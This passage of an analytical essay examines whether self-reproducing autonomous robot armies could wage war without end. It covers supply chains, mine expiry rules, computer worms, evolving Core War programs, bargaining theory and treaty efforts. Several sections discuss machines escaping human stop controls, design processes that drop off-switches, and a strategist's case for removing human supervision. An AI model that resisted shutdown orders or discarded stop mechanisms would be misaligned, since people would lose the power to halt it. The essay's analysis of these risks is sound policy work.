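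Chip production is even further from running without people. In a modern chip plant, robots carry silicon wafers between machines, and people rarely touch the wafers. But engineers keep the machines adjusted, and specialised companies in several countries supply the machines and chemicals, so a plant that looks almost empty can depend on thousands of people elsewhere.

Explosives receive less attention in these plans, although an attack drone is of little use without them. Syrskyi's figures for Russia's 2026 plan include 7.8 million warheads and other payloads, slightly more than the number of FPV drones. Explosives come from a separate chemical industry with its own raw materials, and a container of nylon cannot replace it. The drones from the Essex flew only as practice opponents.

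### Mines, power and factories

Some industries have run with few people for years. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto uses driverless trucks to haul iron ore and driverless trains to take it to port. Supervisors oversee them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People still plan the mine and maintain the machines. Hauling suits automation because the trucks repeat the same routes on roads closed to the public. In a war, attacks could crater those roads and disrupt the supervisors' link to the mine.

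By the early 2000s, the Japanese company Fanuc had robots building other robots in a plant near Mount Fuji that could run unsupervised, with the lights off, for as long as 30 days. This is the closest familiar example of machines making machines, but other companies supplied the chips, bearings and metal, and people looked after the equipment. In 2025, the American companies Figure and Apptronik announced plans to use their humanoid robots in the factories that produce them. Using them there would save some labour in final assembly, but it would not bring the robots any closer to making their own motors and chips.

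Power stations and solar farms also need few people from day to day, but they need more when they are damaged. Laga cites data that Ukrainian drone attacks had interrupted about 17 percent of Russia's refining capacity by mid-August 2025. Getting a burnt refinery working again means inspecting the damage, ordering unusual parts and improvising, none of which resembles the repeated tasks that robots do best. Soldiers at the front also need energy, and ground robots carry batteries and generators to them along with other supplies.

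### The links compared

The ratings in this table are judgements about how much human work each link would lose if everyone stopped working, including the people who make its imported parts. They assume a force roughly on the scale of the war in Ukraine.

| Link | What machines do | What people still do | What comes from outside | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed frames | Make most of the part | Design, load, clean and check | Printers, nylon, metal | Moderate |
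| Transport near the front | Carry supplies and the wounded | Steer, load and rescue stuck robots | Satellite links, spare parts | Moderate to high |
| Energy | Run plants from day to day | Build, refuel and repair damage | Panels, turbines, fuel | High |
| Raw materials | Haul ore, run trains | Plan mines, maintain machines | Mining equipment, spare parts | High |
| Final assembly | Repeat fixed steps in some factories | Fit, solder, adjust and test | Nearly all components | High |
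| Command | Plot routes, steer briefly, mark possible targets | Choose missions and control most machines | Satellites, chips, software | High |
| Motors, magnets and batteries | Perform many factory steps | Set up lines, inspect, solve faults | Refined materials and parts, often from China | High |
| Explosives | Handle some dangerous steps | Supervise, inspect and move materials | Chemicals and equipment | High |
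| Repair | Print some spare parts | Find faults, fit parts, recover wrecks | Tools and components | Very high |
| Chips | Move and process wafers | Design, calibrate and maintain | Specialised machines and chemicals from several countries | Very high |

Dependence on people and dependence on imports do not always go together. A government could in principle avoid importing magnets by making them with a large workforce, or it could import them and have robots fit them, which would remove the need for workers but not for imports. Narrow tasks, such as printing a frame or crossing a few kilometres of ground, have the lowest ratings, while repair comes near the bottom because every other link needs it.

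### Running for years without people

The longest unattended interval in the 45-day mission was two days, and Fanuc's robots could manage about a month. An endless war would need every link to run for years. Lengthening a demonstration is not a simple way to close that gap, because a run without trouble proves surprisingly little about how rare trouble is. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If nothing goes wrong in n days, the true rate of failure could still be as high as

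3 / n per day

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. A factory that ran perfectly for 30 days might therefore still need help once every ten days on average. Showing that it needed help less than once in ten years would take 30 years without a failure.

Engineers could shorten the wait by testing many copies together, since 360 identical factories running for a month add up to 30 years of operation, but this works only for faults that are equally likely on any day. A month's test would miss faults that develop slowly, such as worn bearings, cracked insulation and the buildup of small errors in machine tools, however many factories took part.

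Stockpiles can hide a missing link for even longer. A factory with a year's supply of bearings looks self-sufficient for a year, and a stock of chips could last far longer. A fair test would have to continue until every stock had run out and the factory was using only what it had made. The test would also need an opponent. The Essex faced rough seas but no enemy fire, while a self-supplying army would have to find and repair damage that an intelligent enemy had deliberately made hard to fix.

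## Weapons and programs that continue without their makers

Some weapons, such as mines, stay dangerous for decades after the people who deployed them have left or died. Some computer programs, such as worms, have kept copying themselves after their creators abandoned them. A self-supplying army would have to both last for years and reproduce, and nothing so far has done both in the physical world. No factory has run for years without people.

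### Mines that outlast their wars

A landmine needs no fuel, crew or orders, so it can still explode after a ceasefire. Mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 1,955 people and injured 4,930 in 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) ("A dark year for mine clearance"). These figures come from Landmine Monitor, the yearly count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives Landmine Monitor's total as 6,929 casualties, about 84 percent of them civilians. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that the total was 10 percent higher than in 2024 and that at least 65 countries and territories have confirmed or suspected minefields.

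Many of the victims lived in countries still at war, such as Myanmar, which had 1,891 casualties. But in Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, in the year after the Assad government fell, as civilians returned to land that the war had left full of explosives. Explosives from wars that ended decades ago are still widespread in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam. In February 2025, an old grenade killed two toddlers in a Cambodian village that had been a battlefield in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2014, a shell from the First World War killed two building workers in Ypres, Belgium.

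Sea mines can last as long, and they can also drift. In spring 2022, mines that had come loose in the Black Sea turned up off Turkey and Romania, neither of which was at war.

The number of mines in a minefield only goes down. Some explode, deminers remove others, and the rest slowly corrode. A minefield can't repair itself or lay new mines, so the harm continues only because clearing the mines is slow, expensive and dangerous.

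### Rules for switching a mine off

Governments have been trying to limit how long mines last for more than a century. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 (text published by the U.S. State Department) banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The time limit began when human control ended, as anyone worried about a runaway army would want. But *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it doesn't cover modern mines that detect a ship without touching it. The study does credit the convention with influencing customary law.

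The main rules for land mines are in Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have also discussed autonomous weapons. It has been in force since December 1998 and had 107 parties by 2025, according to the United Nations. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), to give it its formal name, requires two safeguards in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter:

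- **Self-destruction.** A mechanism blows the mine up. No more than 10 percent of mines may fail to do this within 30 days.
- **Self-deactivation.** The mine stops working because an essential part, such as its battery, runs out for good. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work.

If a tenth of the mines fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99 percent of those. This assumes the two safeguards fail independently, which may not be true if a mine hits a rock on landing.

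Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same standard unless soldiers keep them in a marked, fenced and monitored area and clear them before leaving. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack no longer has to maintain the fence or monitor the area. The rules for scattered anti-tank mines apply only "to the extent feasible". The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines.

American mines were supposed to be much more reliable than the treaty requires. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites the Pentagon's claim that 99.99 percent of them self-destruct. Over 14 years, testers had tried almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, and none was still live afterwards. By the rule of thumb for tests without a failure, the true failure rate there was below about one in 22,000.

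American forces used about 118,000 such mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait reported finding 1,977. The Pentagon doubted the contractor's data, and one figure looks wrong: the contractor listed 746 anti-tank mines of one type, but American forces had recorded firing only 432 of that type. Without those 746, the count is still more than 1,200, about a hundred times the number expected for the whole war. According to the Army's own field manual, 2 to 5 percent of scattered mines failed to self-destruct as intended, which fits the contractor's findings much better than the official claim does.

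The 1,977 mines were about 1.7 percent of those used, well within the 10 percent that the protocol later allowed. The contractor's count does not show how many had dead batteries, so it is unclear whether they would have met the stricter limit of one in 1,000. Former employees told GAO that some mines seemed to explode with nobody near them more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against mines, cited court documents showing that 40 percent of the anti-personnel mines from another American system were hazardous duds.

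The gap between the results at the proving ground and in Kuwait suggests that an expiry date for robots could also be less reliable in the field than in tests. The backup, a battery that runs down, works in mines only because nobody recharges them. It would be weaker in a self-supplying army, which would charge and replace batteries all the time.

### Worms without masters

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008 and reached millions of Windows computers. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers blocked most of the channels its makers could use to send it instructions. The makers later abandoned it, but it kept copying itself. In 2015, researchers at Delft University of Technology reported that nearly a million computers still had it. The following year, staff at the Gundremmingen nuclear power station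 in Germany found it on a computer with no internet connection, where it had done no known harm.

Conficker shows that a system can go on reproducing for years with nobody in charge of it. But without instructions it did little except spread, so it did not go on fighting a war. It also ran on computers that other people had bought, plugged in and failed to update. As owners repaired or replaced those computers, the number of infections slowly fell.

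NotPetya did much more damage in far less time. The American and British governments blame the Russian military for releasing it against Ukraine in June 2017. It wiped data at Ukrainian banks, ministries and companies, then spread to firms around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. Whoever released it could not call it back once it had left Ukraine. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

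After the NotPetya worm struck, Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It had lost nearly every copy of the data that described its network, but one survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the computer offline before the worm could reach it. NotPetya ruined the computers it ran on, so it used up the machines it needed to spread further. The outbreak was over within days, though its victims took weeks or months to recover.

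Both worms could copy themselves quickly because people had already made the computers, just as von Neumann's machine was surrounded by spare parts. A robot army could grow in the same way by taking over enemy robots with malicious software, which would be much faster than building new ones. But this would not increase the total number of robots in the world, so factories would still have to replace the robots that both sides lost.

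### Programs that fight and evolve

Researchers can't set two robot armies against each other, but they have done something similar with programs since the 1980s. In Core War, a game from 1984, players write short programs, called warriors, that fight inside a simulated computer. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) explains the rules. The memory is a ring, usually of 8,000 cells, and each cell holds one instruction. The simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code, and it dies when it has no process left to run. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through the memory, some search for the enemy before striking, and others copy themselves.

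Warriors that copy themselves are hard to kill, and players know them for drawing many of their battles. Such a draw is the nearest thing in the game to an endless war, and it ends only because the simulator has a time limit. It depends on a rule that gives every surviving warrior the same amount of running time, however much of its code the enemy has destroyed. The rule works like the safe home base that made stalemates easier in the mathematical models of combat, but a self-supplying army would have no such base.

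The American ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to see what would happen if programs like the warriors in Core War had no designer. Around 1990, he put a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself into a simulated computer called Tierra. The simulator introduced random errors into the copies, and when the memory filled up, it deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made the most mistakes.

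Parasites soon appeared. One kind was only 45 instructions long and had lost the code for copying itself, so it used its neighbours' copying code. Some neighbours then became immune, and others took over the parasites' running time to make more copies of themselves. Ray had not designed the parasites or the defences.

People sometimes cite Tierra as evidence that self-copying weapons would become ever more dangerous, but it also suggests they could become less effective. Its parasites did well by dropping a function and relying on other programs to perform it. In an army, a robot that took parts from its own side's factories and avoided the front might leave more copies than one that fought. Too many such robots would weaken the army, and an enemy that had prevented this could then defeat it. Evolution might therefore end a war between machines or split it into several smaller ones, like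 the fight among the claws at the end of Dick's "Second Variety".

Kumar and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI replaced random errors with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Their system starts with one warrior. The model writes new warriors and alters existing ones, and the simulator tests each in 20 battles from random starting positions. To keep the search varied, the system saves the best warrior of each type, with types defined by how many processes a warrior starts and how much memory it covers. The winner of a round becomes a champion, and the system then searches for a warrior that can beat all earlier champions at once.

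The experiments began with single rounds, each aimed at one of 294 warriors written by people. The model's first attempts, with no evolution, beat 1.7 percent of these warriors on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each target, the evolved warriors together could beat or tie 96.3 percent of them. But a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9 percent, because it had adapted too closely to a single opponent.

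Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting points. Later champions did better against human-written warriors they had never faced, and one warrior beat about 80 percent of them. Warriors from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, although their code remained as varied as before. This trend was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

Some warriors formed rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Making each new warrior face a longer list of past champions, rather than only the latest one, reduced these cycles by 77 percent. A war could be endless if rivals arrived at similar designs, so that neither had much of an advantage, or if the advantage kept passing between them. But the experiment brings every defeated champion back unchanged for the next round, while in a war the side with the worse design might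 not survive until the advantage returned to it.

### Whether an army of machines would evolve

A program can copy itself in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, so an experimenter can watch thousands of generations, whereas building a robot takes metal, energy and factory time. Even under optimistic economic estimates, a robot economy would double about once a year at first, so a century of war would allow about a hundred generations.

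Evolution by natural selection also requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how successfully they reproduce. Some self-copying machines would not meet these conditions. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, distinguish replicators that only copy themselves from those that also evolve and those that also make other goods. A self-supplying army would have to make weapons as well as copies of itself, but it would not have to evolve.

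Robots from a factory differ slightly, but mostly in ways that they can't pass on. If a lucky batch of steel gives one robot an unusually strong arm, the next robot will still be built from the same design file. In von Neumann's terms, a change has to be on the tape for later generations to inherit it. Computers copy files with very few errors, and a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, reveals almost any accidental change. A factory could refuse to build from a file whose checksum was wrong, which is a stricter check than any living thing has. Errors that build up in worn machine tools might be inherited without being in the file, but most of them would make the next generation worse.

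Even a useful change would spread slowly. Suppose one machine in an army of 667,000 has an inherited improvement that lets it and its descendants make 10 percent more copies than the others in each generation. Its descendants would need about 140 generations to make up half the army. At one generation a year, the war would have to last about 140 years for that to happen.

Deliberate redesign is much faster than waiting for lucky errors. In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model proposed changes and a simulator discarded the bad ones. An army with AI designers could do the same and send new software to every robot overnight, as Ukrainian technicians already do on a small scale. New bodies would take longer because factories would need retooling. The simulator would also have to be accurate. In Core War it is perfect because the programs fight inside the simulation, but a drone that flies well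 in simulation may fail when it meets real mud and jamming.

Redesign of this kind could weaken human control without giving robots any urge to survive. If the designers rewarded only victory, they might discard a stop mechanism that used weight or computing power. People could forbid such changes, but checking every design would be hard. When Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from a warrior's code how well it would do against a range of opponents, their best statistical model explained only 46 percent of the variation.

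Inheritance matters most for stop mechanisms. Suppose that an army of 667,000 robots meets the protocol's standard for mines, so that one robot in 1,000 keeps working after its expiry date. If these were mines, people would have 667 left to clear. If the surviving robots still had working factories and doubled every year, they could rebuild the whole army in about ten years. If their timers had failed because of a few bad components, the new robots would have good timers and would eventually stop too. If the fault was in the design file, every new robot would inherit it, leaving only robots that could not expire. Designers could reduce this risk by putting separate timers in the factories, which would be far fewer than the robots and easier to inspect.

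## How wars end, and who could end this one

A timer in a factory would end a war automatically, something people have always had to do themselves. Governments have surrendered or made terms, soldiers have gone home, and parliaments have refused to fund the fighting. Political scientists have studied how wars end for decades, and some of these endings would still be possible if nobody worked in an army's supply chain.

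### How long wars last

The Correlates of War project, a database that American political scientists began in the 1960s, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. About half ended within six months. If every war had the same chance of ending in any given month, only one in 256 would have lasted four years, and the list would probably contain no such war. It contains at least seven, including both world wars, the Vietnam War and the Iran–Iraq War, so wars must differ a great deal in how easily they end.

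In *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996), D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam found that strategy, terrain and the balance of forces explained much of the difference in how long wars lasted. Once they allowed for factors like these, a war's age made no difference to its chance of ending, which suggests that wars don't end just because they have gone on for a long time.

Long wars often end without a winner. Iran had retaken most of its territory from Iraq by mid-1982, but it fought for six more years before accepting a ceasefire close to the old border. Tanisha Fazal found in *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War* (2013) that states used to sign peace treaties after most wars but have rarely done so since 1950. Even a ceasefire without a treaty needs someone on each side who can order the shooting to stop.

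The database counts a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. A war that destroyed only machines would not be included, however long it lasted. All the evidence about how wars end therefore comes from wars that killed many people, and the deaths may be part of why those wars ended.

### Why enemies do not settle sooner

Iran and Iraq could have stopped at the old border in 1982, but they kept fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, treats this kind of waste as the central puzzle about war. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever result the war produced.

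Suppose that A and B are dividing something worth 1, and that A would win all of it in a war with probability p. The war would cost A an amount cA and B an amount cB. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If x is A's share in a settlement, both sides prefer settling to fighting whenever

p − cA < x < p + cB

The width of this range is cA + cB, so there is room for a deal as long as war costs something. In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 over war.

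He considers three things that could block a deal. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but he thinks payments or taking turns could usually solve this. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Private information is a more serious obstacle. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff. If both players were certain of victory, each would value the war at $80, and no split of $100 would satisfy both. The third obstacle is commitment. No authority can enforce a bargain between states, so a state may refuse a good offer because it expects the other side to break its word later.

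On this account, machines would make wars easier to start by making them cheaper. If the war in the example cost each side $1, the range of acceptable splits would shrink from $40 wide to $2. Much less overconfidence would also be enough to prevent a deal. At a cost of $20 each, no split would satisfy both sides if each put its chance of winning above 70 percent. At $1, that threshold would fall to 51 percent.

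It is harder to explain why a war would never end than why it would cost little. After ten years of stalemate, neither side has much reason to expect victory, and even a small yearly cost adds up. Each side also learns from the fighting what the other was hiding, according to *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes that treats war itself as a kind of bargaining. Overconfidence should therefore fade, unless both armies keep redesigning their weapons and so have new secrets to hide.

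Commitment problems would not fade in the same way. If both armies could double in a year and had room to grow, a side that kept its factories running for six months after the other had stopped would have about 40 percent more machines. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, also argues that commitment problems are the larger danger, and predicts that they will tempt states to attack before a rival gets too far ahead. The lecture notes add that peace can be expensive too. A truce that required both sides to keep a million robots ready forever might save so little that neither would sign it.

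### Leaders who fight on

Fearon deliberately treats each state as a single decision-maker. He notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it. He thinks this matters a great deal in practice, but leaves it for others to study.

In *Every War Must End* (1971), Fred Iklé, a strategist who later became a senior Pentagon official, argued that governments plan the opening of a war with great care but hardly think about how to finish it. Japanese officers worked out the attack on Pearl Harbor in detail but had only a vague hope that the United States would then tire and negotiate. Once a war is going badly, the people who want to stop it have to defeat colleagues who call them traitors, and peace often comes only after a new government takes power.

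Hein Goemans explained in *War and Punishment* (2000) why some leaders continue a war they expect to lose. A democratic leader who loses a war usually loses office but faces no further punishment. A dictator with a strong police force can often stay in power after a modest defeat. Leaders in between, who repress their people but not thoroughly, risk prison, exile or death after any defeat. Because a small loss is hardly better for them than a total one, they keep fighting in the hope of a recovery. Goemans's main case is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders increased their demands as their prospects got worse.

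A self-supplying army of loyal robots could protect a leader from his own people, which would make him more like the secure dictator who can safely admit a modest defeat. But it would also let him gamble on victory for much longer, since he would not run out of soldiers or have to ask a parliament for money. This protection matters only if he wants peace but fears the consequences. A leader who still hoped to win would have little reason to stop.

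### Which brakes would still work

Deaths are the most obvious reason to end a war. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by roughly the same amount each time American casualties grew tenfold. An army of machines would have no soldiers to lose, but bombs aimed at its power stations and factories would still kill people who lived nearby, so there would still be some pressure to end the war, though less. Deaths can also prolong a war, because leaders don't want to admit that soldiers died for nothing. Losing robots wouldn't give them that reason to keep fighting.

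At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its output on the fighting. A self-supplying army would pay no wages and buy nothing, so it could keep fighting after the treasury was empty. It would still use land, metal and electricity that people could have used for something else. Those people would have a strong reason to want the war over, but they could no longer end it by refusing to lend money or pay taxes.

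Mutiny would disappear as a check on war. In late October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British. Their revolt spread from the ports to the cities, and within two weeks the Kaiser had gone and Germany had signed an armistice. Its generals had already asked for one, so the sailors hastened the end of the war more than they caused it. In 1917, soldiers in nearly half of France's divisions had refused to attack, and the French army gave up large offensives for months. Such refusals work because an army can't quickly replace everyone who takes part. A software fault could disable as many machines at once, but a war becoming pointless would not cause one.

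Public opposition usually has to work through one of the other things that can stop a war, such as a lack of money. In 1973, Congress stopped American combat in Indochina by cutting off its funding. The same vote would not stop an army that needed no money, unless the army had an off-switch and someone used it to comply with Congress.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this point more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI took over those roles one at a time, citizens would lose influence without any coup or robot rebellion, and no single step would seem like the time to object. By the same argument, a government whose army supplies itself can ignore a public that wants peace.

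Retired people do little paid work, yet governments listen to them closely because they vote, which counts against this argument. Norway gets a large part of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy, but it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Elections also depend on officials and police who will enforce the result. If machines did that job, enforcement would depend on whose orders they followed. Kulveit and colleagues give a good reason to expect public opposition to lose power, but this would not happen automatically, and a law that left parliament in control of the machines' off-switch would preserve much of that power.

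Losing its industry would still limit how long a side could fight, and might limit a robot army more than a human one. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germany's synthetic fuel plants made 175,000 tons of aviation fuel in April 1944 and 5,000 tons in September, after Allied bombers had attacked them. Germany fought on for about eight months by using up stocks and relying on infantry, who need far less fuel than aircraft. A robot army would have no infantry to fall back on. Its factories would also be its only source of replacements, so an enemy that destroyed them would eventually destroy the army.

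A self-reproducing robot army could also be defeated, but it might not be able to surrender. Most defeated armies stop fighting long before they have lost every soldier, because someone with authority tells them to. Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, and his successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, had German forces surrender about a week later. A few soldiers never get the message, or don't believe it. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, thought the leaflets announcing the end of the war were forged. He lived partly on food taken from villagers and gave up only in 1974, when his former commander flew in and relieved him in person. A robot designed to resist hacking might reject a real order to stop in the same way, but it couldn't recognise a trusted face as Onoda did, and it could build more robots.

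### Would machines make peace?

Capable machine commanders might be better at ending wars than people are. Fearon points out that officers with the same information can reach different conclusions about a coming battle because war is complicated. Better analysis would remove some of those disagreements. Machines would not fear prison after a defeat, as leaders do in Goemans's account, and two of them could negotiate without resting or losing their tempers. They might even let each other inspect their software and continuously count each other's factories, which would make promises much easier to check.

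Better analysis would not remove all of the obstacles. An army that reveals its true strength may also reveal how to defeat it. Software can change after an inspection, and a small factory can be hard to find. These problems would make verification difficult but not hopeless. Human governments have verified arms agreements without being certain of each other's intentions.

A commander would also need a reason to settle. In Fearon's model, if neither side minds taking risks, the room for a deal comes entirely from the costs of war. Suppose a machine has instructions to recover a province and give no weight to the resources it uses. Its c is then zero. If the enemy's is also zero, no deal exists that both would prefer to fighting, however skilled the negotiators. Designers could avoid this by specifying which losses matter and what the machine may concede, but those are political decisions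 that a government at war might not want to write down in advance.

Even if the commanders refused to settle, one side would probably win, according to mathematical models of combat. A clear victory would usually end the war, but if nobody on the losing side could surrender, the winner might have to find and destroy every factory. Victory might also prevent later wars. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) discusses a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single authority that makes the highest decisions for the whole world. Zweibelson thinks that an AI singleton could free humanity from war, but that trying to create one could start a catastrophic war with rivals building their own.

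### Keeping the power to stop

A government that wanted to negotiate would keep the power to halt its army, but it could lose that power if its communications failed or an attack killed its leaders. It might also give up control on purpose because it believed it would otherwise lose the war.

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes that last case in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He expects AI to run at least the decisive opening battles of future wars. He argues that any country that keeps people "in the loop", or even "on the loop" as supervisors, will lose, because its forces will be shattered as soon as a human slows them down. Officers would instead write their intentions in advance, probably in tens of thousands of pages, and AI agents would carry them out. Some agents would travel with the swarms in case communications failed. Lacey wants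 people to keep the decision to start a war, except in immediate self-defence, but the commander's instructions would be the last order a human gave.

Lacey's argument is about speed, so it applies best to the first hours of a war. Having a person approve every strike would certainly slow a machine down, but a person could watch for a week and then order a ceasefire without slowing anything until the order came. Human supervision would be even less risky in a stable stalemate, since neither army could win during a short pause. Lacey doesn't expect the machines to fight indefinitely. He thinks losses may use up the drones and missiles before either side wins, or the loser may refuse to accept defeat, and soldiers would then have to fight on the ground.

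His plan does share the fault Iklé found in Japan's. It describes the opening of the war in detail but includes no procedure for offering or accepting terms. If officers did have to write tens of thousands of pages beforehand, they could include procedures for ending the war.

A safer design would make fighting depend on permission that expires. Many American nuclear weapons have coded locks that prevent their use without authorisation. A robot army could shut down unless somebody renewed its orders every month, so that it would stop fighting if the whole government died. This would give the enemy a strong reason to jam the renewals or kill the people who sent them. A longer interval would reduce that risk, and even a five-year interval would rule out a war without end, provided the machines could not renew the orders themselves.

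### What governments have agreed

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get an operator's input before continuing. That rule would limit each engagement but not the number of engagements, so a war could continue indefinitely as a series of short, authorised ones.

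International rules are still being drafted. The November 2026 conference in Geneva gave an expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on a text, and JURIST reports that governments put off deciding whether it would be binding. At least 98 countries supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but the 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording was weakened overnight. A proposal to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol became a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a setback, while the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called it a significant step forward.

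GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the expert group, proposed that states should limit how long autonomous weapons operate, where they operate, and how many attacks they make. States should also prevent the weapons from significantly changing their own missions, and make sure that people can switch them off in time or that they disable themselves. These measures would rule out an army that fought on without orders, if governments followed them. But the draft was provisional, and it used the word "should". According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated when the group finished its work in September 2026 that the final text's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards.

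China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but Breaking Defense reports that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can shut it off. Critics object that this definition leaves out nearly every system an army would want to build. The definition does fit a robot army in an endless war quite well, so a ban based on it could cover such an army even though it would be almost useless against today's drones.

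The two strongest military powers have also discussed human control of weapons directly. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding. He told CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

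Even if both governments kept to Bessent's version, it would cover only the launch of an operation. A human could be the one to start a war, as Lacey also wants, and the machines could then continue it for a century without breaking the agreement. A working telephone line might do more to end such a war. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They have been less willing to join wider commitments. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that both declined to sign a declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain.

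Nearly all of these rules and proposals concern attacks, and none requires people to take part in producing or resupplying weapons. The 2025 draft does ask states not to manufacture autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, but a factory with no workers could make drones that comply. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the definition the expert group adopted in 2026 might cover any sensor or computer that can help a weapon find a target. An ore mine or a motor factory doesn't help to find targets, so it would probably fall outside the definition. The rules that the Red Cross wants to add in a treaty also concern targets, and include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a limit to military objectives (ICRC, 2026).

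Treaties can regulate factories when governments want them to. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare the plants that made chemical weapons, then destroy or convert them under inspection. A similar treaty could require a human signature for each new production run of armed robots, or forbid factories that can run for more than a month without people. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on nerve gas, because the same plant can make motors for delivery drones and for weapons.

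## What it would mean for war to become a natural disaster

Treaties and inspections work only while somebody controls the factories. If nobody did, a war between machines might become something that happens to people, like a hurricane, rather than something they do. Whether that description is right depends on what makes war a human institution and what makes a disaster natural.

### An instrument and an invention

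The best-known account of war as a human activity is *On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Clausewitz’s Definition of War and its Limits*, he began with the practical business of fighting, which he called "nothing but a duel on a larger scale", with each side using force to make the other do its will. He also imagined war in its most abstract form, as a contest of force in which nothing holds either side back.

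Clausewitz thought real wars fall short of absolute war because governments fight them for political ends. A government makes peace once it judges that its aim no longer justifies the losses and effort. A war free of political control would follow only its own laws, and he compared it to a mine that can explode only in the way someone has set it. Two armies of machines carrying out the last orders of governments that no longer exist would come close to such a war.

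The American anthropologist Margaret Mead, in *Warfare is Only an Invention* (1940), argued that people could have done without war. She defined warfare as a conflict in which two groups each send an army, even one of fifteen people, to kill members of the other. By that definition, war was an invention, like writing or trial by jury, and some peoples had never had it. The Inuit fought, murdered and stole one another's wives, but she reported that they never organised one group to attack another. The Andaman Islanders, who lived even more simply, did have wars. Neither a violent temper nor an advanced society could therefore explain war, and she concluded that the Inuit had no wars because they lacked the idea of war.

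Later researchers found that some Inuit in Alaska had fought organised wars, so Mead's main example was too sweeping. Her argument still holds if any people has lived without war. *Margaret Mead's war theory kicks butt of neo-Darwinian and Malthusian models*, a defence of her theory in Scientific American, adds that many conditions are enough to start a war but none is necessary.

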